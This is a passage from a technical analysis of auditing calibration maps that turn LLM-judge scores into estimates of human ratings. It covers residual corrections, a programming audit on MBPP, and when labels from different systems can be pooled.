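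On 15 shared prompts in Sood's sample, GPT-5 rated the prompt variant 0.087 above the base system, while the judge scored it 0.007 below. With so few prompts, this difference could easily be chance, but an audit of that size couldn't rule out a real error that large.

The judge and GPT-5 also used the same instructions. People apply standards that are not written in any prompt, so a map from judge scores to human ratings may transfer less well than these results suggest.

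### The programming audit

In the programming experiment, the systems wrote code for 257 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and unit tests supplied the labels. GPT-4o mini, the judge, predicted the chance that each program would pass. The estimated pass rates below are each system's true rate minus its mean residual.

| System | True pass rate | Mean residual | Map's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
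| GPT-4o (source of the labels) | 87.4% | | |
| GPT-4o with expert prompting | 87.2% | passed the audit | |
| GPT-4o with minimal prompting | 87.4% | passed the audit | |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy system | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the buggy system's residual to sparse labels, because 31% of its samples scored below the tenth percentile of the base system's scores. Given the earlier calculation, sparse labels are unlikely to be the whole cause.

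Whether labels are sparse below the tenth percentile depends on how many of the base system's 974 samples have labels. If all of them do, about 97 labeled samples lie there, enough to estimate the pass rate to within about 0.10. If only 5% do, about five lie there, and sparse labels become a much better explanation.

For GPT-4o mini, the map estimated a pass rate of 87.4%, exactly the base system's rate, when the actual rate was 80.9%. A map that ignored the judge and predicted 87.4% for everything would have produced the same residual of −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the residual to the judge rating its own programs, and they sensibly warn against using a model to judge itself without an audit. But they report elsewhere that the judge's pass rates on correct and incorrect code differed by only about 0.05. The scores of a judge that weak would barely change when quality dropped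 from 87.4% to 80.9%, whoever wrote the programs. Nothing in the result suggests that missing labels caused the residual. Self-preference may have contributed, but showing that would require having a similarly accurate judge from another family score the same programs.

In both experiments, every system that passed the audit had about the same mean label as the system that supplied the map. Both systems with clearly lower means in the programming experiment failed, as did the unhelpful system in the Arena. The audits caught the bad cases, but the passes are much weaker evidence that a map still holds when two systems really differ in quality, which is usually why people compare them.

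### Pooling old and new labels

After an audit, the team has two sets of labels and must decide whether to fit one map to both. Pooling the labels is valid if the expected label at each score is the same for both systems. The judge and the rating instructions must also be unchanged, and both sets of labels must be random samples of the responses at each score. The two systems can have very different score distributions, because the map only describes the average label at a given score.

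If the relation between judge scores and human labels differs between the two systems, a map fitted to their pooled labels will be wrong for both. For judge scores between 0.8 and 0.9, A has 20 labels and B would have about 16 of the 85. If A's labels average 0.81 and B's average 0.71, the pooled value is about 0.77, which overrates B by 0.06 and underrates A by 0.04. When the old system has many more labels than the new one, the pooled map mostly describes the old system.

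For B's 850 covered responses, the labels contribute a standard error to B's mean of about 0.013 with A's labels alone, 0.018 with B's 85 labels alone, and about 0.011 with the two sets pooled. But if A's map is off by the same amount at every covered score, pooling gives a smaller typical error than B's own labels only when that amount is below about 0.027. The 85 labels can measure it only to within about ±0.04, so an audit of this size can't establish that the systems are similar enough for pooling to reduce the error.

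The solution is to fit the map to the pooled labels and then apply the residual correction described earlier, using B's own random labels. The corrected mean is approximately unbiased even when the pooled map is wrong for B, but its standard error is close to what B's own labels would give alone.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the level by default after a failed audit. They mention adding the mean residual to the estimate, but object that this "only fixes the mean". A level claim depends only on the mean, so the corrected estimate with its wider interval is a legitimate result. However, the team shouldn't reuse the map for individual scores, subgroups or a later version of the system.

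Labelling every system thoroughly may be too expensive when there are many. In that case, the *CJE* documentation recommends pooling labels across systems and auditing the shared map on held-out responses. For only a few systems, it recommends labelling a random set of responses from each. The software can also fit the map using only a separate archive, so a team can keep its new labels for the audit.

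Pooling gives the team a map that extends below 0.30, but every label in that range comes from B. If a third system, C, also scores there, the histogram will show no gap. But the bottom of the map describes how people rate B's failures, and C may fail differently. The team should include some of C's low-scoring responses in C's own audit.
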